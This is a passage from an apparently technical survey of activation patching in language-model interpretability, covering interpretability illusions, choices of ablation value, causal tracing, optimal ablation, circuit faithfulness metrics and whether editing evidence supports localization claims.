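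A reduction of 100% would bring the logit difference to zero. The MLP direction had a large effect, but removing its disconnected part eliminated most of it, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model choose the right name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal. It also closely matched the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

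The researchers tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so the direction in the MLP was not just overfit to its training examples. But they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain nothing learned about the task, so a strong effect is poor evidence that the trained MLP learned anything about it.

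They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. They also studied *rank-one editing*, which changes a fact by making a simple adjustment to one MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, these edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, which also depended on a disconnected part. This helps explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact successfully in layers that did not seem to store it. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately create a new pathway, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

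### The reply from the developers of distributed alignment search

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and described the effect as a feature of how networks spread information over many neurons. Natural activations will usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a good description of what the network represents can include a disconnected part.

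They illustrated this by applying the test to h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries x. The output depends only on how far the hidden activation extends along (0, 2, 1). The direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. The test therefore seems to rule out the one direction that is certainly correct.

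But the 20% figure comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it, and the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. With rescaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the full effect remains. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this calculation it makes the illusion smaller.

The rescaled test doesn't support the argument of Makelov and colleagues in this network either. Removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 and rescaling gives the same vector, so the direction they designed to be illusory passes too. Without rescaling, this direction keeps 40% of its effect and does better than h₃. The test cannot tell the two candidates apart because the network has only one output and only one direction affects it, a problem that an MLP with 768 outputs does not have.

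Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The model solved the task 91.6% of the time, but patching the direction in the MLP produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and note that distributed alignment search reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They also point out that the reduction in logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50%.

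Unlike that example, the sentences in the experiment had an average logit difference of about 3.5. Reducing that by 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components normally contribute to the answer and three effects of this size would reverse it. The effect is real but too weak to show that the direction controls the model's choice.

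The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction matches only a trivial algorithm, "return the donor's answer", and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

### What remains disputed

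The two groups largely agree about the name task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70% accuracy, while the direction in the MLP reached 4%. They too concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names.

They still disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect only when someone patches it. In the copying network, we can describe the hidden layer in different coordinates, with one axis along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and another along (1, −1, 0)/√2. The first axis then contributes x to the output, the second contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x:

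x − x + x = x

In this description, the "illusory" direction does carry x when the network runs normally, but another direction always cancels its contribution. Patching along the "illusory" direction changes one contribution without the other, although the two normally change together. Wu and colleagues see this as a case where a network has more than one correct description.

Makelov and colleagues accept that cancellation is possible and that they have no definition of the true explanation. They consider cancellation unlikely in real models because they expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained strong signals that cancelled out. Grant and colleagues also think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, though it could arise if the activations vary in only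 a few directions, as they do in the copying network.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the dispute as being about how common the problem is in practice. The evidence from one task and one set of facts can't settle that, but it does support Makelov and colleagues' practical advice to search in the residual stream and to confirm how the model uses a direction as well as what happens to its output. At the last position, information from every earlier component has to pass through that stream, so a patch there is less likely to create a route that bypasses the normal one.

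### What a distance check can and cannot show

Some software now warns researchers about unusual activations. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a library for studying reward models that can check each patch using the *Mahalanobis distance*. This measures how far an activation is from the average, allowing for how much the activations vary in each direction:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average natural activation and Σ describes how the coordinates vary and how they are correlated. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5. The second state's distance is larger because it combines values that rarely occur together.

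Nadaf's library flags patches whose activations are far from natural ones. It labels the divergence harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one, and gives each patch a reliability score.

The right threshold for Mahalanobis distance depends on the number of dimensions. The residual stream in the models Nadaf tested has 4,096 dimensions. If its activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, a typical natural activation has a distance of about 64. A threshold of 3, which would suit the two features above, would flag nearly all natural activations unless the researcher first rescaled the distance. Researchers can set a safer threshold by measuring the distances of natural activations that were not used to calculate μ and Σ.

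Even a well-chosen threshold can't show whether a patch uses the normal mechanism. In the copying network, natural activations lie on the line (x, 0, x). Patching h₃, the unit that carries x, gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the line. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 away. A threshold between these distances would reject the h₃ patch and accept the illusory one.

A small distance doesn't guarantee that a state is natural. In the four-input network, the class-A average has a distance of 0 from the class-A mean, but it never occurs. An activation copied from an ordinary run can also conflict with the rest of the recipient run, and a check at the patched site alone will not detect this.

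Classifying divergence by effect size doesn't solve these problems. A divergent patch can have a large effect through a normal pathway, as in case 2 of the four-input network, and a patch with no visible effect may have caused a dormant change. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* evaluates such checks more directly, by scoring detectors on interventions where researchers know whether the divergence is pernicious. It also describes training a generative model on natural activations and using it to move altered activations back towards the natural ones. As with the convex hull, the effect might change because the correction removed a hidden pathway or because it altered the information the researcher wanted to test.

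### Leaving the distribution on purpose

Sometimes an off-distribution patch is the right experiment. Grant and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to confirm that a direction is in the behavioural null space. Natural activations may vary too little along that direction to test this seriously.

The output of the copying network depends on h₂, since setting h₂ to 1 raises the output by 2. Patching h₂ from another natural run can't show this, because h₂ is 0 in every natural run and the patch replaces 0 with 0. Setting h₁ to 100 doesn't change the output, which supports the claim that the output doesn't depend on h₁.

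If a direction has no effect even at extreme values, it is unlikely to matter at ordinary ones. An effect at extreme values shows that the network can respond to the direction, though it may never do so on natural inputs.

A null result can still depend on the size and sign of the change. In the four-input network, u₂ responds to h₂ only when h₂ is above 0.5. If h₂ starts at 0, lowering it by any amount or raising it to 0.4 has no effect on u₂. A convincing test of "no effect" therefore uses changes of several sizes, in both directions and from several starting states.

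## How the replacement value changes the result

The replacement values that researchers commonly use in ablation remove different information, so they can give different answers about the same component.

An invented attention head in the John and Mary task shows the difference. In every sentence, the head adds 5 to the logit of each name, because a name should come next, and another 1 to the logit of the recipient's name. Without the head, "Mary" has a logit of 2, "John" has 1 and "the" has 4.

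| Head's output | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 | 6 | 4 | Mary |
| Zero | 2 | 1 | 4 | the |
| Mean | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4 | Mary |
| Resampled from a sentence where John is right | 7 | 7 | 4 | Tie |

Replacing the head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, and the model no longer predicts a name. The mean, taken over sentences where each name is correct half the time, still raises the logits of both names but doesn't favour either one. Resampling also raises the names' logits, but it favours the wrong name. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 1 after both zero and mean replacement, so a researcher who recorded only that difference would not notice that zeros had changed the answer to "the".

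Each method asks a different question:

| Replacement | Question | What stays in place | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if this output were absent? | Nothing from the site | The constant part of the output matters, or zero is an ordinary value there |
| Mean | What if this output were typical? | Whatever the averaged inputs share | The inputs have a common format and their activations form one cluster |
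| Noise | What if the component's input were corrupted? | The rest of the prompt, and whatever survives the noise | No matching counterfactual input exists |
| Resampling | What if this output came from another input? | Whatever the two inputs share | A suitable donor exists and fits the recipient run |

Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs, but an attention head's output may never be close to zero.

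The replacement value can even determine which circuit counts as correct. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only to get each token's position. This connection seems essential when its value is replaced with zeros, which destroy the position information, but unnecessary under resampling, which replaces the information with an exact copy because positions are the same in every input.

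Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero replacement but tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling too, and adapted two of the methods to test connections instead of whole components, all three recovered it perfectly. For the John and Mary task, they similarly advise using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means if it should only explain which name the model outputs.

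### Causal tracing

Noise became a common choice through *causal tracing*, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The method has three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and store the activations.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings.
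3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its clean value.

The effect of the activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the noisy run. Causal tracing is therefore a form of denoising that uses a corrupted prompt instead of the counterfactual input.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points. The MLPs seemed to matter most at that token. Restoring about ten neighbouring MLP layers together raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and then edited facts by changing one of those MLPs.

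Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a second sentence with the same number of tokens, but its strength matters. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings, the clean and noisy runs differed too little to measure the effects of single activations well. Noise that matched the distribution of real embeddings gave smaller effects, but they were still large enough to trace. These checks did not compare noise with a real counterfactual prompt.

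### Noise and token replacement

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the key tokens against replacing them with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They tested both methods on factual recall, simple arithmetic, naming the recipient, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation.

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts, with both prompts in a pair having the same number of tokens. Patching the MLPs at the subject's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16 when the corruption was noise. With token replacement, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. For addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, however, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result.

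The methods also identified different attention heads. On the task of choosing a later year, token replacement found four heads known from earlier studies, while noise gave scattered results with little overlap. On the task of naming the recipient, noise made one early head look harmful, although that head normally helps by detecting the repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise put the model into states it had not encountered in training, so they examined the attention of the name movers. On clean sentences, these heads gave the recipient's name 58% of their attention. After token replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

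The divided attention is weak evidence by itself, because a model that couldn't identify the repeated name might also divide its attention. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Recovery was 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, so under noise something other than the missing signal from those heads was still disrupting the name movers. Zhang and Nanda called their evidence tentative and recommended token replacement whenever suitable tokens are available.

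The choice of which tokens to corrupt also mattered. The researchers had missed two of the three name movers by changing only the repeated name, but they found all three with most combinations of corruption and metric when they corrupted the first two names instead.

Researchers still add noise to the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked words, and reports an early site at the subject's last token and a late site at the answer position in all four models tested. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also adds noise, but scores the result by logit difference. It chooses layers using one set of facts and tests them on another.

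### The output metric

Zhang and Nanda also compared three ways to score a patch: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Measuring probability can miss components that hurt performance. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", heads that lower the recipient's logit. After token replacement, the recipient's name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was a drop of about 0.027, and patching one of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, detected both heads.

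The metric also changed where factual recall seemed to happen. The figures below divide the total effect of patching MLPs at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token, which causal tracing had singled out.

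Patching several layers together can also strengthen a peak. Restoring neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The MLP peak that Meng and colleagues found therefore describes the joint effect of a group of layers and does not show that any one of them stores the fact.

### Optimal ablation

To help choose between zeros, means and other replacement values, Li and Janson (2024) ask a more precise question in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which is how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. They argue that a replacement can harm performance in two ways. *Deletion* removes information the model needs. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model into a state that no training input produced. Only the harm from deletion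 measures what the component contributed.

Replacing a component's activation with zeros, a mean or a randomly resampled activation removes everything the component conveyed about the particular input, because none of these replacements depends on that input. Li and Janson call these *total* ablations. Adding noise is a *partial* ablation, because some of the original information can remain. Patching in an activation from a counterfactual written to match the original input can also preserve some of that information, because the two inputs share features.

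If two total ablations do different amounts of harm, the extra harm must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore use the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the site is set to a

The loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original model's. No total ablation can have a lower average loss than replacing the activation with the best constant. Resampling, for example, inserts many different constants, and the average of their losses can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

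Suppose a site takes the values 2, 4 and 12 equally often and passes them straight to the output, and the loss is the distance between the new output and the original one:

| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 6.00 |
| Resampling | 4.44 |
| Mean (6) | 4.00 |
| Optimal constant (4) | 3.33 |

Zero replacement makes the site look almost twice as important as the optimal constant does, although both remove all information about the input.

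In a real network, no formula gives the optimal constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues do the same in their benchmark, MIB, training for up to 1,000 steps.

Li and Janson measured the importance of every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared these rankings with one from hand-written counterfactuals, in which three unrelated names replace the originals. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

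Li and Janson also replaced the noise in causal tracing with an optimal constant. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while noise gave at most 20.2% for any five attention layers. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly. Some of this contrast may come from the fitting, because they trained the constant to make the restored run as accurate as possible, though they tested it on new prompts.

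Optimal ablation is a good way to test whether a task needs the information a component provides about each input. It is less suitable for predicting what would happen if the component failed, because a failed component's output would not be chosen to minimize the loss. The best constant may also be a vector that never occurs naturally, and it could reduce the loss through a hidden pathway. Like the mean, the constant can preserve facts that hold for the whole task, such as that a name should come next.

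### Scores for whole circuits

To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and check how well the remaining components reproduce the model's output. The result is the circuit's *faithfulness*. For the John and Mary task, Kevin Wang and colleagues calculated it from average logit differences:

faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

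The circuit scored 87% in an experiment that replaced the outputs of whole heads with means and also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit did not use them.

Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means. Ignoring token positions also gave lower scores, even though ablating only the heads outside the circuit and leaving the circuit's heads intact at all positions is in principle a looser test. Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the test distinguished between positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. If Wang and colleagues had gotten such a score, they might have lost confidence in the circuit or added different connections to it.

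Scores rose when the researchers used more sentences to calculate the means, and when they calculated a percentage for each sentence before averaging. The second change raised scores because small logit differences inflate the percentages, just as small gaps inflate recovery. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when results on many sentences are poor.

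Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. The studies' scores therefore can't show which circuit is the most faithful.

The choice of replacement also affects which circuits researchers find. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the John and Mary task, Li and Janson reached a loss 88% lower with optimal ablation than with resampling, and 62% lower than with means. They also compared the circuit Wang and colleagues identified by hand with the best circuits from automated search. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-identified one, while with the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as evidence that spoofing had made the hand-identified circuit look worse than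 it was. Another possible explanation is that tuned constants help many circuits perform well, which would narrow the differences between them.

### Ranking circuits of equal size

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Chuqin Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits even if absolute scores vary. They were concerned about *context distortion*, in which replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components compute under different conditions than in the intact model. A circuit might then score well because it performs well with the replacements, rather than because it captures the model's normal mechanism.

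They compared circuits with the same number of connections (or heads, in one task), so neither had an advantage from its size. Each circuit received two scores:

- **Faithfulness, F,** measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, using KL divergence on 100 prompts. They calculated it with resampling, means and zeros.
- **Behaviour, Q,** is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. They always measured it with resampling, using three donors for each prompt. On Greater-Than, the task of choosing a later year, they instead counted how often the circuit's answer was late enough.

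If B is the circuit with better behaviour and W the one with worse behaviour, faithfulness *misranks* the pair when:

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

They first made alternative circuits by editing known ones, swapping between one component and 75% of the components for others outside the circuit. This let them test the score without relying on a search method. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked:

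| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness under zero replacement predicted Q no better than chance, which would misrank about half the pairs. Geng and colleagues also found misranking in ten small artificial networks with known mechanisms.

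They then compared circuits from four automated search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the four language-model tasks, the circuit with worse behaviour scored better on faithfulness under resampling in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG.

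To test whether context distortion was responsible, they selected 100 misranked pairs, 50 from resampling and 25 each from means and zeros. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of signals outside the circuits, restoring each set to its values in the intact model and checking whether the circuit with better behaviour then scored higher on faithfulness. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

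### How much of the finding survives

A circuit cannot run without some value in place of everything outside it, and Q uses resampled values. Calling one circuit "behaviourally worse" because of its Q score wrongly suggests that Q is independent of any ablation. If faithfulness under zeros disagrees with Q, different circuits score better under zeros and under resampling, but this doesn't show that zeros are wrong. In the model that counts the letter "x", for example, a circuit that includes the connection for positions would do better under zeros, while under resampling that connection takes a place in the circuit that another could fill.

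Faithfulness and Q can also disagree when the replacement is the same, because they measure different aspects of the output. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%:

| Circuit | "Mary" | "John" | Same answer as the model? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 99% | 1% | Yes | 1.57 |
| W | 49% | 51% | No | 0.0008 |

B scores higher on Q and W scores higher on faithfulness, but W arguably describes this model better, because the model is close to a tie. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer. They also repeated the comparison with the logit difference and the difference in probability, and found similar rates for the search methods under resampling (16.4% and 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence), which shows that the problem is not unique to KL divergence. But both alternatives also measure the size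 of the model's preference, while Q counts only whether the answer matches.

Most of the misrankings under resampling were also small. Among circuits from the search methods on the language-model tasks, the median loss in Q was 0.67 percentage points. For tasks with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, a difference that another sample of prompts could easily reverse.

Counting only losses of at least 5 points gives a better idea of how often the score makes a serious mistake by the standard of Q. These figures, calculated from the counts that Geng and colleagues report, are shares of all pairs in the language-model tasks:

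| Circuits | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by the researchers | 0.7% | 5.9% | 21.0% |
| Found by search methods | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

When faithfulness and Q both use resampling, large disagreements are rare. The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore overstates how often faithfulness leads researchers to a much worse circuit.

The evidence that rankings depend on the replacement is much stronger. The circuits and their Q scores stayed the same while the misranking rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, so the change must have come from faithfulness. This conclusion doesn't require Q to be the right measure of behaviour. The output metric also matters. Under zero replacement, the logit difference misranked about 25% of the edited pairs on Greater-Than and 79% on the recipient-naming task, where KL divergence misranked 19.5%.

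The restoration experiment shows that signals outside a circuit can change which circuit scores higher, since the researchers changed nothing else. But the success rate could be high even if most attempts failed, because each case needed only one success in up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of reversing the ranking, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. Checking the result on new prompts makes it unlikely that the reversal was specific to the original prompts, but it doesn't show that restoring signals generally favours the better circuit. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. One useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes faithfulness prefer the worse circuit. If that happened nearly as often, the 96 reversals would show that the rankings were fragile rather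 than that restoration had corrected them.

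## From a measured effect to a claim about mechanism

In the first worked example, patching one attention head's clean output into the counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 4 points. A researcher could draw any of these conclusions from that result:

| Claim | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "This patch raised the logit difference by 4 points on these inputs." | Nothing beyond the measurement |
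| Mediation | "This head mediates the choice of name." | In ordinary runs, the head passes on information that the model uses to choose the name |
| Mechanism | "This head is the mechanism that chooses the name." | No rival account of how the model chooses the name fits the evidence equally well |

A patch can have an effect through a hidden pathway even if the patched component mediates nothing in ordinary runs. A name mover head in GPT-2 small does mediate the choice of name, but it is only part of the mechanism, because the model has several such heads and backups for them.

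"Mediates" can also mean, in a narrower technical sense, that the component's indirect effect isn't zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this effect has a single value once researchers specify the model and the intervention. A large value still doesn't show that the mechanism is located in that component.

### What identification requires

Evidence *identifies* an estimand if, together with the stated assumptions, it rules out all but one value. The same idea applies to whole explanations, such as circuits. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same data.

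*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to an OR network, in which two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1. There are four candidate circuits, and each one predicts what the network would do with every component outside the circuit held at 0. The last two columns show what happens when a researcher sets one component to 1 while the input is 0:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
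|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary runs rule out only the empty circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and no other general preference can break the tie, because the two components have identical roles. Denoising, which here means patching in one component at a time from a run with X = 1, rules out both single-component circuits. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

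The circuit that passes the tests is the entire network, which is bound to reproduce its own behaviour but, in a language model, is far too complicated to serve as an explanation. Researchers therefore also have to decide which explanations are simple enough to accept. Several of those may fit the tests equally well, or none may fit.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify claims using Pearl's *causal ladder*, whose three rungs demand increasingly strong evidence. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, and that some users manage to *jailbreak*, or trick into complying:

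| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | The model computes refusal at this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
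| Counterfactual | On one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

They want every paper to state its estimand, its *intervention class* (the manipulations the claim is about) and its *equivalence class* (the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart). For an invented patching study of refusal, these might be:

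- **Estimand:** the average change in the probability of refusal over 200 harmful prompts, when the activation at layer 12 and the last token comes from a harmless prompt with the same wording apart from one phrase.
- **Intervention class:** replacement with activations from such matched prompts, but not with zeros or averages.
- **Equivalence class:** every mechanism that would produce the same change. In one, the layer carries the judgement that the request is harmful. In another, it carries a decision to refuse that the model has already made.

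Written out like this, the study clearly supports a claim about the layer's effect, and it clearly leaves open what the layer represents.

### What rerunning a network can settle

Joshi and colleagues also argue that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual question means inferring the unobserved circumstances of the case from what happened (*abduction*), making the hypothetical change (*action*), and working out the result with those circumstances held fixed (*prediction*). They argue that activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two steps need.

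Abduction is hard in medicine because a patient's recovery depends on many unmeasured factors. In a single run of a network, there is almost nothing to infer, because the circumstances are the input and any random numbers used to sample the output, and a researcher can store both. The network itself is the structural model, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have output if layer 5 had taken its value from "The Colosseum is in". Anyone with the model can find out by running it with that change. They also define necessity for a single input counterfactually, so a component is necessary if the output would have been different with that component set to zero. This can also be checked with one ablated run, although a different replacement value might give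 a different result.

Researchers can also run a network on the same prompt with and without a patch, so they can see the patch's effect on each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts without the patch and 60 with it. The patch might have caused refusal on ten prompts and changed nothing else, or it might have caused refusal on 35 and prevented it on 25. A clinical trial in which each patient receives one treatment would show only the totals, but comparing both runs for every prompt distinguishes the two cases.

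The objection from Joshi and colleagues is stronger when the question doesn't specify a patch. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" refers to a concept that different vectors could represent. Answering "Would it have refused if its training data had been different?" requires a new training run. In a long conversation, the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers, and we can't observe what the same user would have written after different answers. Their claim is therefore too strong for fully specified patches within a run, but reasonable for many of the counterfactuals that matter for safety. Their list of open questions includes when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

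We can compute any counterfactual of this kind and still not identify the mechanism. Each rerun adds another fact about how the network responds, but several explanations may predict all the facts collected so far.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often check a claim about which component is responsible for a behaviour by editing that component. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count this as further evidence for the claim. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J gets right.

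For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME, the rank-one editing method that Meng and colleagues had developed alongside causal tracing, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They repeated this at nine layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

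rewrite score = (probability of the false answer after − before) / (1 − before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 achieves 0.97 of a possible 0.98 increase, so its success score is about 0.99. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

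That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because edits averaged 99% success at layer 6 and over 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The high success rate is also evidence against using edits to confirm a location, because edits worked at layers where tracing had found little.

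Tracing results predicted editing success best when the editing task most resembled tracing. In that task, the researchers added noise to the subject of the sentence and trained the edit to restore the right answer. Even then, tracing results explained only about 3% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments covered short factual prompts and two models, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

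### Edits at random heads

A successful edit is better evidence of where a behavior is located if edits elsewhere fail. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

The starting point was an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. It picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a mean-difference vector (true answers minus false ones) to each of their outputs while the model writes. With this method, the chosen heads did much better than 16 sets of randomly selected heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

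But the same activations had determined both the choice of heads and the vectors, so the method might have produced poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore optimized an edit for each set of heads, training it to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. The edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as one across all the heads, but edits at random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well.

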